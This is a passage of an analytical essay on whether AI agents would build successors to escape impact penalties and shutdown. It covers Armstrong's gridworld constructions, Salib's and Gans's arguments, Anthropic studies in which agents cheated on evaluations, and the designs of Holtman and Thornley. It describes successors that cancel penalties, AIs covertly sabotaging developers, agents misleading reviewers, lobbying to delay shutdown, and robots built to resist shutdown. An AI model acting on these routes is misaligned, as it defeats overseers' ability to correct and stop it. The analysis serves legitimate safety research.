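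Armstrong acknowledges that the weak point is the step from building a successor in one action to real construction, where each stage could trigger the penalty. For the general case, he offers only limited support: there is no proof that it is impossible, and he expects a superintelligent agent would find a way. Each goal added to the penalty is another quantity the agent must hold steady throughout the work, and the parts, time and energy come out of its own resources. But the penalty doesn't have to be zero, only lower than the agent would incur by doing the job in any other useful way.

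### Stepwise inaction

Under the stepwise baseline, the successor ends up with no restriction. In the gridworld, the robot programs it to do nothing for two turns and then whatever the robot wants. Because of the delay, activating the successor doesn't immediately affect the robot's prospects, so the robot incurs no penalty. The robot then does nothing, and the stepwise baseline never penalizes an idle agent. The successor can therefore go anywhere, including onto the red button, without adding to the robot's penalty.

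Designers had already noticed that comparing one turn at a time can also miss delayed damage. If a robot places a vase on a conveyor belt, the belt may not smash it until five turns later. Designers therefore added rollouts, which compare how the two states would develop over several more turns if the agent followed a fixed policy, usually doing nothing.

If that fixed policy is anything other than doing nothing, the successor can get around it by protecting the maker's prospects only while the maker follows the policy. The maker then does nothing, which departs from the policy and frees the successor. If the policy is to do nothing, the successor cannot tell the imagined future from the real one, because the maker does nothing in both. The successor must then behave as it would under the inaction baseline, counted from the moment of its creation.

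Armstrong corrected his first version of this part and credits a reader called Gurkenglas with finding the flaw. In the discussion below the post, a reader had asked whether the robot would incur a penalty for any signal to its successor, since the successor would sit still if the robot only waited but run all over the grid if the robot signalled first. Another objection was that the design looks circular, because the successor's behaviour depends on which action best serves the red-button goal, and that depends in turn on how the successor will behave. Armstrong answered that the successor needs no such calculation. The robot can wire it to get out of the way if the robot starts moving, and then moving towards the red button is plainly the best way to pursue that goal.

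In 2020, Armstrong and a critic debated rollouts in comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. The critic argued that a rollout would show whatever the successor went on to do, so the agent would be penalized for creating it without anyone having to define a successor. Armstrong replied that the question is whether this penalty is larger than the penalties for the alternatives. Designers want the agent to do something, so they will set the penalty's weight low enough to make some useful action worthwhile, and creating a successor may bring a smaller penalty than any safe useful action. The critic agreed that this was the right comparison.

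The critic also saw why an agent might want the change. Under stepwise inaction with rollouts, an agent driving a car on a winding road is penalized every time it steers, because doing nothing at a bend would mean a crash. If it built a successor to do the driving, it would avoid those repeated penalties. The critic thought the repeated penalties were a general flaw of rollouts that designers needed to fix, and fixing it would also remove one reason to build a successor.

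### When the penalty is for having too little power

The results differ if the designers penalise losses of power instead of gains. Armstrong puts the robot 15 turns from the red button and penalises it whenever it gets further away. A successor can go straight to the blue button while the robot stays where it is, but this does not undermine the penalty, because the robot keeps its own ability to reach the red button.

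He tests the point by taking away the successor's legs, so that the robot has to give up its own. If it does, and the successor is independent, the robot can no longer reach the red button. If the successor presses the button within 15 turns, the robot loses points from then on, because the button works only once and the robot can get nothing more from it. If the successor doesn't press it, the robot loses points for no longer being able to reach it. An obedient successor avoids these losses because the robot can still reach the red button by ordering the successor onto it.

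A successor that the robot cannot command lowers the penalty for gains in power, while one that it can command lowers the penalty for losses. Turner's formula penalises both because it uses the absolute difference, so the robot would need a successor that could always restore its power to the original level but never raise it above that level. Armstrong thinks this is feasible, and compares the robot to a person who must keep little cash in his pocket but be able to get more, and so spends his cash and carries a bank card.

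Armstrong's general result under the inaction baseline is that a successor lets an agent grow stronger than the penalty would allow, but not weaker. He notes that this is the opposite of what is needed to restrain a powerful agent.

### Three penalties compared

Armstrong applied the analysis to three proposed impact measures: twenty billion questions, relative reachability and attainable utility. Twenty billion questions, his own earlier proposal, tracks a very large number of facts about the world and penalises changes in them. Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, penalises an agent for making states of the world harder for it to reach, so that it avoids breaking things it could not mend.

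| Impact measure | Can the agent build a successor without penalty? | Does the successor defeat the penalty under the inaction baseline? | And under stepwise inaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility | Probably | Mostly | Yes |

Under the twenty billion questions measure, an agent can easily build a successor, because an extra machine in a sealed room changes none of the tracked facts. The successor is of little use, though, because any change it makes to those facts counts as much as if the agent had made it. Relative reachability refers to a particular agent, but it penalises only losses of ability, which successors do not help to hide. Under the attainable utility measure, an agent has the most difficulty building a successor and the most to gain from one.

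Limiting results therefore has an advantage over limiting the agent's own powers only if the baseline is fixed at the start. The stepwise baseline fails for all three because it compares the result of each turn with what would have happened if the maker had done nothing that turn. Designers like the stepwise baseline because the inaction baseline is hard to apply in a world that changes by itself, so they have to choose between a cleaner measurement and one that a successor does not cancel.

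### Replies and repairs

The successor needn't be disloyal for this to happen. A reader of *Appendix* suggested that the successor would have commitments to keep its maker's prospects level. Armstrong answered that the successor has exactly the same goal as its maker, including the penalty. But the penalty refers to the *first* agent's power, so the maker has to avoid becoming too powerful itself, while the successor only has to keep the maker from becoming too powerful, which is much easier. The successor may even weaken its maker to keep the penalty low. The reader doubted this, because building a machine that will cripple its maker should itself incur a large penalty unless the damage is reversible.

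Thornley's view, covered in the discussion of the building condition, is that a perfect copy of a restricted agent keeps the limit. For a low-impact agent, this is true only if the copy's penalty applies to the copy's own power. If the penalty still applies to the original's power, the copy loses the limit without any retraining.

Another reader blamed the formula's comparison with doing nothing. Deleting that comparison would give an agent a reason to stop successors from becoming too good at the other goals, but also a reason to stop people from doing so, because the formula cannot distinguish a successor from a person. The reader argued that when a couple's son breaks a vase, who is responsible depends on many things, including his age, and that a robust penalty might need similarly detailed rules. Turner disagreed, calling responsibility a "red herring" and pointing out that simple penalties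 had already worked in complex environments.

He nevertheless took the successor problem seriously and called it the main open challenge for impact measures. Within days of Armstrong's long post he proposed a repair, which was to use the agent's *own* task as the gauge of its power. His reasoning was that agents mostly seek power to do their tasks better. A successor could fool the old gauge by holding down its maker's ability to pursue irrelevant goals. To fool the new one it would have to hold down its maker's ability to do the very thing that the maker wants, and Turner asked why the maker would build it at all. In its final form the penalty was

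λ × max(V(after a) − V(after ∅), 0) ÷ (V(now) − Q(now, ∅)),

where V is the best score that the agent could expect on its own task and Q(now, ∅) is that score if it wastes a turn first. The agent pays only for gains, and dividing by the cost of a wasted turn stops the penalty from shrinking to nothing as the agent gets stronger. In a small test world with an off switch, agents under the original formula disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less. Under the new one they did so only when λ was 0.125 or less.

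Armstrong found a way around this too, using an observation by another reader, Ofer. Suppose the successor takes N turns to build. The maker programs it so that, if it is finished on time, it holds the maker back for one turn and then pursues the task. If it is finished a turn late, it pursues the task at once. At every stage, the maker then has the same prospects whether it keeps building or pauses for a turn, so the difference in the formula is zero. Once the successor exists, the maker does nothing, so it incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline. Turner basically agreed. He thought that because the problem had survived all his changes, there was evidence that it was harder than the others, though not strong evidence that it was insoluble.

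Critics raised other problems with the repair. One imagined an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory. The new penalty would make it lose points for reading biology textbooks, because they make it better at its task, but not for letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic, because that doesn't improve its ability to do the task. Another critic doubted that "pursue the task without becoming more able to pursue it" has a clear meaning. Turner answered with the example of a factory manager who must make many paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. The critic asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine or buy better steel.

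Krakovna, also on AXRP (2021), doubted that any impact measure could be both useful and neutral about human values. If she is right, designers cannot rely on a formula that treats all goals alike. Even a measure informed by human preferences would not necessarily be safe from successors, because it would still have to apply to what a successor does.

Existing experiments provide little evidence about Armstrong's argument. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that agents trained with his penalty behaved conservatively and kept options open in toy gridworlds and in complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. These results suggest that the penalty helps prevent accidental damage, but they do not test whether an agent able to build a successor would do so. In 2020 Turner suggested coding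 Armstrong's gridworld as a project for newcomers to the field, so at that point Armstrong's argument rested on constructions like those above rather than on the behaviour of trained agents.

Later designs have kept the low-impact penalty but rely on it less. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* combines five separate scores, in order of priority: deference to people, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact, and a limited reward for the task. It measures low impact with an extension of attainable utility preservation that works with the agent's beliefs. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower score can make up for a loss on a higher one. So even if an agent built a successor that cancelled the low-impact score, that alone would not make it worthwhile for the agent to deceive people or put the off switch out of reach.

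## The case that successors are a bad bargain for their builder

The robot in Armstrong's gridworld gains by building a successor it cannot command, and the plan works because the successor does what the robot designed it to do. An agent in the real world could not count on that. People worry that a capable AI system may develop goals its makers never intended, and a few authors have argued that an AI agent has the same reason to worry about any successor it makes. In terms of the building condition, they think q, the chance that a successor serves its maker, is low enough to deter most agents.

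The law professor Peter Salib makes this argument at length in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He is answering the common forecast that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. When he writes of AIs fearing their successors, he means only that an agent that plans well will act as if it feared them.

### How a successor threatens its maker

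Salib borrows three premises from the usual case that advanced AI endangers people: a system of any ability can have any goal, almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running and gather resources, and it is hard to give a system exactly the goal its maker intended. None of these requires the maker to be human, so he applies them to an AI that makes another AI.

Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips builds a stronger AI and sets it to collect the world's steel. The steel collector starts dismantling the computers its maker runs on. The maker tries to disable it, but the steel collector can't collect steel if it is switched off, so it destroys its maker first.

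His argument applies somewhat more strongly to restricted agents, though he is not writing about them. A successor built without the limit has the reasons for seeking power that the limit removed from its maker. It may then seek its maker's money and computers, so limiting the successor would protect the maker as well as people.

In this argument, the maker's destruction matters only because its goal then goes unserved. Salib accepts that an agent might gladly let a successor replace it if the successor were perfectly aligned with its highest priorities. Likewise, an agent that does not mind being switched off should still be deterred by the prospect of a successor with the wrong goal.

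### Why copying the objective does not copy the goal

The paperclip AI could avoid its mistake by giving the successor the same goal it has. This seems easier for the AI than for people, who cannot write down everything they want. The AI can exactly copy its objective function, the formula that scored its behaviour in training.

Salib gives two reasons why copying the formula may not work. First, the formula may credit each agent only for the paperclips it makes itself. The maker and the successor would then compete for metal, and the successor would win because it is more capable. The maker could avoid this by having both agents share a single formula, so that any paperclip counts for both.

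The second reason is that the maker may not be pursuing the formula. Training rewards whatever behaviour scores well, and an agent can come to pursue something that merely went along with a high score, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. In one experiment he describes, an AI learned to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were scarce. In a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. His other example is people. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness but produced creatures who care about food and sex. He asks how many people would give up the goal of not starving in return for descendants who were 20% more fertile.

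In his main example, a maker learned to make paperclips by bending metal. Its formula rewarded paperclips, but it came to value bending. It builds a more capable successor under the same formula, and the successor finds that casting paperclips in moulds is far more efficient. The formula rewards casting heavily, so the successor comes to value casting above everything else. The successor scores much better by the formula, but the bender has no interest in cast paperclips, and the caster takes metal that the bender could have bent. Each then has reason to get rid of the other, and the bender would have done better not to build the caster.

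Salib expects this drift to be the normal result of training capable agents. Many goals correlate with the intended one during training, so an agent is likely to earn its first rewards by pursuing one of those, and later training may build on it. Concrete goals such as finding food are also easier to plan around than abstract ones such as fitness, and developers discard systems that openly chase the reward signal itself. An agent that wanted to give its successor the goal it had actually learned would have to find that goal among its own billions of parameters, which is the same interpretation problem that people face when they try to align AI.

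The example's conclusion depends heavily on total disagreement between maker and successor. If the maker valued paperclips highly and bending only slightly, it would lose little if its successor were a caster. In the building condition, F (the maker's score if the successor goes astray) would be almost as high as S (its score if the successor serves it), so even a low q would hardly matter. The argument therefore needs a separate premise, common in discussions of capable maximisers, that a small difference in goals leads to a large loss once the successor is powerful.

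### When an exact copy is a rival

An agent could avoid training a successor by making exact copies of itself. The copies would have the same goal, but Thornley notes that a perfect copy would also keep the limit. Salib thinks copying is still dangerous if the goal refers to the agent itself. For example, if the goal is to maximise the metal that *this* agent bends, each copy will want to do the bending. He expects such goals to be the default, because an agent would learn very little from a formula that rewarded it whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip. He adds that large groups, such as corporations and governments, often behave in ways that none of their members want.

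His account of goal misgeneralization makes this prediction less certain. If only one agent makes paperclips during training, then the goals "make many paperclips" and "let there be many paperclips" lead to the same rewards, so by his reasoning the agent could learn either one.

A goal that refers to the agent lowers a different term in the building condition, S, and leaves q unchanged. An agent that values only metal it bends itself gains nothing when a successor bends metal, however loyal the successor is. The agent might still build a helper to fetch metal for it, so such goals do not remove every reason to build.

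Faster hardware is the safest kind of self-improvement Salib considers, and he calls it relatively low-risk. But it could require something as large as a semiconductor factory, which people would probably notice. He also thinks running much faster might change an agent's priorities.

### Gans's model of a paperclip AI

The economist Joshua Gans earlier reached a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The model is a "jungle economy", adapted from Piccione and Rubinstein, in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. People are ranked by strength s, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest, and f(s) is the amount of resources held at each rank. An AI that wants paperclips enters this economy with no resources. If it is stronger than everyone and can always turn more resources into more paperclips, it takes everything.

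The AI has to acquire that strength. Reaching strength y costs c(y) and lets the AI take whatever weaker people hold, so it chooses y to maximise

∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y),

which is what it takes minus what the strength costs. If each step up the ranking brings in more than it costs, the AI goes all the way to the top.

As an invented example, suppose people hold 100 units of resources, spread evenly across the ranks, and the AI needs c(y) units to become strong enough to take from the weakest fraction y of people. If c(y) = 40y², even the last increase in strength uses fewer resources than it gains, so the AI takes all 100 units and has 60 left after building its strength. If strength requires twice as many resources at every level, the AI stops at y = 0.625 and leaves the strongest 37.5% of people alone. The AI must also build its strength from resources it already has, so the first step must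 require none. Gans remarks that philosophers usually suppose an AI would start by persuading people or trading services with them.

He then changes how the AI gets stronger, with two assumptions:

- An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs that have specialised goals.
- Improving power takes an AI that specialises in accumulating power.

To become powerful, the paperclip AI would have to switch on a second AI whose goal is power. The second AI would be stronger than its maker and would spend everything it took on becoming more powerful, leaving the paperclip AI with no resources and no paperclips. The paperclip AI can make at least some paperclips without the power-seeking AI, so it never switches that AI on. It is willing to switch on a research AI, which cannot seize anything and depends on its maker for resources. The research AI also declines to create a power seeker, for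 the same reason. The paperclip AI therefore stays weak and gets its resources through voluntary trade, which leaves nobody worse off.

Gans acknowledges that his conclusion depends heavily on the first assumption. He defends the assumption by pointing to the advantages of specialisation, but says his paper cannot settle whether a single AI could grow more powerful while keeping its original goal. If an AI could do this, the model would again end with it taking everything.

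The result also depends on the power seeker being disloyal. Gans considers whether the maker could give it the goal of gathering resources and handing them over, but he argues that such an AI would have to decide when its work was finished. Switching itself off is irreversible, so if it saw some chance that its maker would need it again, it would have reason to stay on and keep gathering power, using resources that its maker wanted for paperclips.

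This shows that the two AIs would have different interests, but his proof works only if the maker ends up with nothing. In the invented example, a successor that kept a tenth of the 60 units in reserve would still hand over 54. If the paperclip AI could get only 10 units by trade, it would be much better off building this successor.

Allowing for some chance of loyalty changes the result further. Suppose a loyal power seeker delivers 60 units, a disloyal one delivers nothing, and trade brings in 10. Ignoring other drawbacks, the AI gains by building if q, the chance of loyalty, exceeds 10 ÷ 60, or about 17%. In general, the threshold is D ÷ S, the score from working alone divided by the score through a loyal successor. An AI with a huge goal and poor prospects on its own should therefore accept very bad odds. But if an AI wanted only as many paperclips as 10 units could make, even a perfectly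 loyal successor would add nothing. The bargain is worst for agents that can already reach their modest goals alone, and designers hope that restricting agents will make them like this.

Salib calls the model excellent but says it depends on two strong assumptions: that an AI can improve itself only through specialised power seekers, and that the AI cannot solve the alignment problem. He says his own argument needs neither, but it still needs a milder form of the second, that an AI finds alignment about as hard as people do.

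### Reasons an agent might build anyway

Both authors imagine a successor that is more powerful than its maker. But an unrestricted successor can have the same abilities as its maker, which makes the bargain better. The caster went wrong because it found strategies its maker had not thought of. A successor with the same abilities is easier to predict and test. The maker could also delete each copy after a short task and forbid it to copy itself.

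Equal ability does not guarantee equal power, though. In Gans's definition, an agent has a control problem when the AI it switches on has different interests, wants more resources than the agent and everyone weaker hold, and has more power. A copy without the limit could soon meet the third condition, since it would be free to collect money and computers while its maker was not. The change that removes the limit may also affect the copy's goal. So the risk is smaller than in the bender's case but does not disappear.

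Some goals do not refer to the agent. The agent in the discussion of the building condition, which wants a hundred letters in the post by noon, does not mind who carries them, so two such agents would not compete for credit. Salib concedes that agents credited for all the paperclips in the universe would have perfectly matching goals. His remaining objection is that training may not instil the goal that the formula describes. This is a much smaller problem for a copy than for a newly trained successor.

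Another objection is that some agents might build unrestricted successors anyway, because they misjudge the risk or accept it. If a thousand agents each had an independent 1% chance of building one, at least one almost certainly would. But copies of the same model would probably decide alike, so the number of different models matters more than the number of agents. With five models, each with a 1% chance, the chance that at least one builds a successor is about 5%. An unrestricted successor that gathers resources can then outgrow the agents that refrained.

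Salib recognises the risk of an arms race. He suggests AIs could cooperate better than people do, because they could show each other their code or infer what an exact copy will choose. He also expects the first AIs able to improve themselves to be few enough to coordinate easily. He thinks the situation may resemble a stag hunt, in which everyone does best by holding back as long as everyone else does, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do. But he admits that an AI could read another's plans from its code only if it could interpret that code, which may be hard.

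AI companies also build successors regardless of what their current systems prefer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that the most advanced models now help develop their successors. So an agent may have to choose between a successor it shapes and one the company shapes without it. That lowers D for an agent that cares about what happens after its replacement. In the first worked example of the building condition, the agent scored 0.80 alone and needed loyalty of just over 90% for building to be worthwhile. If it expected replacement to cut that 0.80 to 0.50, the threshold would fall to about 55%.

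Salib expects human developers to keep working toward superintelligence and suggests that a few capable AIs might work together to stop them by corrupting data, planting bugs or damaging hardware. He presents this as a way AIs might save people from building it. But the AIs would still be secretly sabotaging their developers, which restricted designs are supposed to prevent. So an agent's fear of successors may stop it from building one but also give it a reason to resist people.

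### How well one AI system can train another

Whether AI systems could align successors better than people can is partly an empirical question. AI systems can run more experiments for less money. Salib replies that interpretation is as hard for them as for people, and that if alignment proved easy, people would soon solve it too. Even if he is right, people might not solve it in time.

In the April 2026 study, Anthropic gave nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 the standard problem of getting good performance from a strong model when only a much weaker model is available to teach it. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had been taught with the correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached 0.23. The AI agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work,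 at a cost of about $18,000.

The methods did not always transfer. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, while the second best scored 0.75 on mathematics and worsened performance on coding. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on the production model Claude Sonnet 4 and found a gain of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they drew out the model's knowledge poorly, and they tested only one idea.

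The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked to a service that held the correct answers and returned a score. An agent trying to pass on its own learned goal has no set of correct answers to check against, and success on these tasks does not show that a student has adopted its teacher's goals.

A second study comes closer to the question. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, power seeking and flattery of the user's opinions. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about half an hour, and saw scores on three to five tests of the behaviour. The researchers rejected methods that noticeably damaged general ability and barred the agents from training on the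 outputs of stronger models.

For all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, agents that worked towards only one test did not find methods that worked on other tests. Experienced human researchers proposed ideas for seven of the behaviours, and on these the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a fair comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy attempts.

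An improvement can also leave much of the problem unsolved. In two runs on flattery, the full team of agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

The most relevant experiment used a current model to train a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some training on good behaviour but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The trainer scored 156 and its student 158 on an index of general ability from the research organisation Epoch AI. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 examples and brought the student to 65% on an automated audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training.

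Chen and colleagues caution that the audit covers only the ten behaviours they worked on, and that they did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. A builder whose successor would keep learning needs its goal to survive that training. The student was also barely more capable than its trainer, so the result is only weak evidence about large capability gaps, where Salib's argument is strongest. Sonnet 5 was instilling behaviour that people had chosen and could measure, which is easier than passing on a learned goal of its own.

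The helpers were also a source of error, because 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) involved cheating. In 26 of these cases the agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, in 10 they imitated the format of a test, and in 8 they tried to mislead the system that reviewed their proposals. Some cases fell into more than one group. An agent that delegated the training of its successor would have to check for cheating too.

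*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research can contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even when no system is trying to sabotage it. Many tasks in alignment research have no clear measure of success, so the work could look convincing and still be wrong. An agent decides whether to build based on its own estimate of q. If it overestimated its skill at alignment, it would build when it should not, so people could not rely on the bad bargain to deter it.

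### What a model passes on without meaning to

Other research suggests that a model can pass on traits that nobody put into the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a "teacher" model instructed to love cats produced sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal, even though the data never mentioned animals.

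Traits pass most strongly between closely related models, so a maker might get loyalty with little effort from a successor that is a close relative. Cloud and colleagues found that a love of owls passed between models built on the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that later work has found some transfer between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student learned only from a judge model's scores of the student's outputs. It could still pick up a hidden preference of the judge, but the researchers detected no transfer from judges built on a different base model.

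Even between related models, the effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it appeared when they trained a small add-on to the student but disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the student's background instructions. In one test, the student named a wolf as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time with the same instructions as in training, but only 12.9% of the time with none. An agent could not rely on a successor that was loyal only under certain instructions.

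More complicated traits also pass from teacher to student, but incompletely. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a teacher that answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. In another test, the teacher tried to cheat in every game of computer chess. Its student tried in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without that training. Dubiński and colleagues report that students showed their teachers' traits less strongly than the teachers did in every experiment. They did not study in general which traits pass on.

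The student may also pick up a neighbouring trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a student can shift more towards a related colour than towards its teacher's own. It is also unclear whether students acquire preferences at all. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student of an owl-loving teacher may have learned to favour the idea of owls without coming to like them. A builder that wanted paperclips would find a successor that constantly mentioned them much less useful than one that wanted to make them.

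A successor built from the same base model is the most likely to inherit a restricted agent's goal through the hidden channel, but it may also inherit the agent's limit. The agent wants to pass on everything except the limit, and none of these experiments tested how well a model can do that.

### What the evidence says about q

None of these experiments measured q. No model was asked to pass its own goal to a successor, and no researcher checked whether a successor kept serving its maker once it could stop. The 65% and 72% in the audit are scores for behaviour, so dividing one by the other does not give a probability of loyalty. The evidence suggests q should be higher when the successor shares its maker's base model, when it is not much more capable than its maker, and when the maker can test for the behaviour it wants. A stronger successor with a different base model, working on something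 hard to measure, is a much worse prospect.

How high q must be depends on the agent. The first worked example requires just over 90%. The experiments don't justify that much confidence in a successor trained for a new purpose, though a nearly exact copy might come close. The low-impact robot with the long detour needs only 48%, so Salib's argument gives it much less reason to avoid building a successor.

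For a satisficer with a set level of 0.75 and the other figures from the first example, building remains acceptable as long as q is above about 84%. An agent that does not care what happens after its task ends also loses nothing if a successor later turns against its goal, as long as the successor completes the task first.

These estimates will also change as models improve. In April 2026, the one method Anthropic tried on a production model made no measurable difference. By August, a model could bring an early version of a slightly stronger model to within seven points of the released version. The two studies used different tasks, so they do not establish a trend. Still, an agent's estimate of q may not stay low as AI systems get better at training one another.

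## Shutdownable agents and whether they would pay for a successor that resists shutdown

An agent that doubts its successor's loyalty may still take the gamble if it stands to gain enough. A shutdownable agent should gain little from a successor's power to survive a stop order, because it doesn't mind stopping. But not minding your own shutdown is different from caring whether the agents you make can be stopped, and Nate Soares and colleagues treated the second as a separate requirement in 2015. They imagined an agent with a shutdown button and wanted its scoring rule to do five things:

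1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it has the agent do its normal job.

Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, which restates the list, reports that the designs in the 2015 paper failed the fourth requirement. Nayebi's design with five ranked scores applies the same requirement to an agent's progeny. Hudson explains that this matters because a correctable agent is of little value if it replaces itself with a more capable one that nobody can correct.

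### Holtman's two assembly lines

Holtman says his agents meet all five requirements. His test case is an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. Each petrol car earns it 2 points until people press a button to signal that it should stop making petrol cars. After that, each one loses it 2 points. An electric car earns 1 point throughout. If the agent doesn't interfere, people press the button at the end of the sixth step.

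The agent can also build only nine cars in a step and spend the remaining capacity on lobbying for an earlier or later button press. In Holtman's simulations, an agent with any lobbying power used it to delay the press. When he raised the reward for an electric car after the press to 2 points, the lobbying stopped, and at 2.5 points the agent lobbied for an earlier press. The right balance is hard to set in advance, so Holtman adopts Armstrong's idea of having the agent calculate it when the button is pressed. The agent then receives a balancing reward that raises its score to what it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button.

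Now suppose the agent must choose between two equally expensive assembly lines. A sub-agent that obeys the stop signal runs one, and a sub-agent that ignores it runs the other. The factory's rewards show how the choice depends on the balancing payment, if we leave out discounting:

| | Obedient line | Disobedient line |
|---|---|---|
| Six steps before the press | 120 | 120 |
| Nineteen steps after the press | 190 | −380 |
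| Total without the payment | 310 | −260 |
| Balancing payment | 190 | 760 |
| Total with the payment | 500 | 500 |

Without the compensating reward, the agent strongly prefers the obedient line. But it would score 500 if nobody ever pressed the button, so it also has a reason to lobby against pressing it. The compensating reward removes both its reason to lobby and its preference for the obedient line. If the disobedient line then took even one point less to build, the agent would choose it. Holtman therefore wants society to make sure that stoppable successors are always cheaper to build.

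Once people press the button, the agent has already received its payment and loses 2 points for every further petrol car. It now has a reason to dismantle the disobedient line, though whether it can depends on what it built.

Holtman's claim to meet the fourth requirement is compatible with this indifference if the requirement only rules out a positive reason to build disobedient agents. Thornley objects that agents of this kind act as if they were certain that nobody will ever shut them down, so they have no reason to keep themselves able to respond to a stop order. Holtman, by contrast, reports that his agents acquire an incentive to protect key parts of their safety layer, at least in worlds without strong hostile forces. He also mentions a follow-up paper describing an agent that provably meets every requirement but is still less correctable than people would like.

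### Preferences only between lives of equal length

Thornley's proposal doesn't use a balancing payment. He starts from two theorems, one by Soares and colleagues and one of his own, which imply that agents will rarely lack a preference about when they shut down. Suppose an agent is exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one. If either gets slightly better, the agent will prefer it, and may resist shutdown to get the long run or seek shutdown to get the short one.

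Both theorems assume that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning roughly that a small improvement to either option always breaks a tie. Thornley points out that people's preferences are often incomplete. You might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after someone adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though you prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

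He therefore suggests training agents to satisfy a condition he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, up to its shutdown. The condition has two parts:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths, however much better one of them becomes.

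"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers an option if it always picks that option, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. The condition doesn't specify which same-length trajectories the agent should prefer, so the agent could favour those with more paperclips or more money in its user's bank account. Thornley intends the condition as a safeguard in case training produces the wrong goal.

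Thornley argues that an agent that picks at random would not therefore resist shutdown half the time. A competent agent never considers any length of life strictly impossible, so in practice it chooses between options that make each length more or less likely, rather than between a short life and a long one. He adds the assumption behind his ice cream wheel, that an agent with no preference among several outcomes won't give anything up to change their odds. Together these imply neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability from one length of life to another.

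Thornley illustrates this with a small lottery. An agent that wants paperclips can either allow people to shut it down or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting.

| | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) |

Resisting shutdown gives an average of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 paperclips, and allowing it gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so an agent that maximised its average would resist. A neutral agent compares the options one column at a time. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in each column, and the difference in the percentages doesn't matter to it. For the same reason, it would give up nothing for a successor that did nothing but keep it running.

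### When a neutral agent builds a robot to resist for it

But successors can do other things, and Thornley himself describes a case in which a neutral agent builds a robot that resists shutdown. An agent that wants money for its user earns $1 in each of its first two steps, and during the first step it sees the result of a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent runs for a third step but earns nothing more. If it lands tails, people will probably stop the agent after two steps, but if they don't, it earns $3 in the third. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist the agent's shutdown if the coin lands tails. (Thornley writes "heads", but his figures only work for tails.) The robot raises the combined chance of the coin landing tails and the agent reaching the third step from 10% to 40%.

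If the agent stops after two steps, it has earned $2 with or without the robot. If it runs for three, its expected earnings are

- (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) ÷ 0.6 = 2.50 without the robot,
- (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5) ÷ 0.9 = 3.33 with it.

When the robot is free, the neutral agent builds it. The robot changes which outcomes lead to a third step, so that a long life coincides with good luck more often, but it doesn't make any outcome more profitable. Soares and colleagues called this "managing the news."

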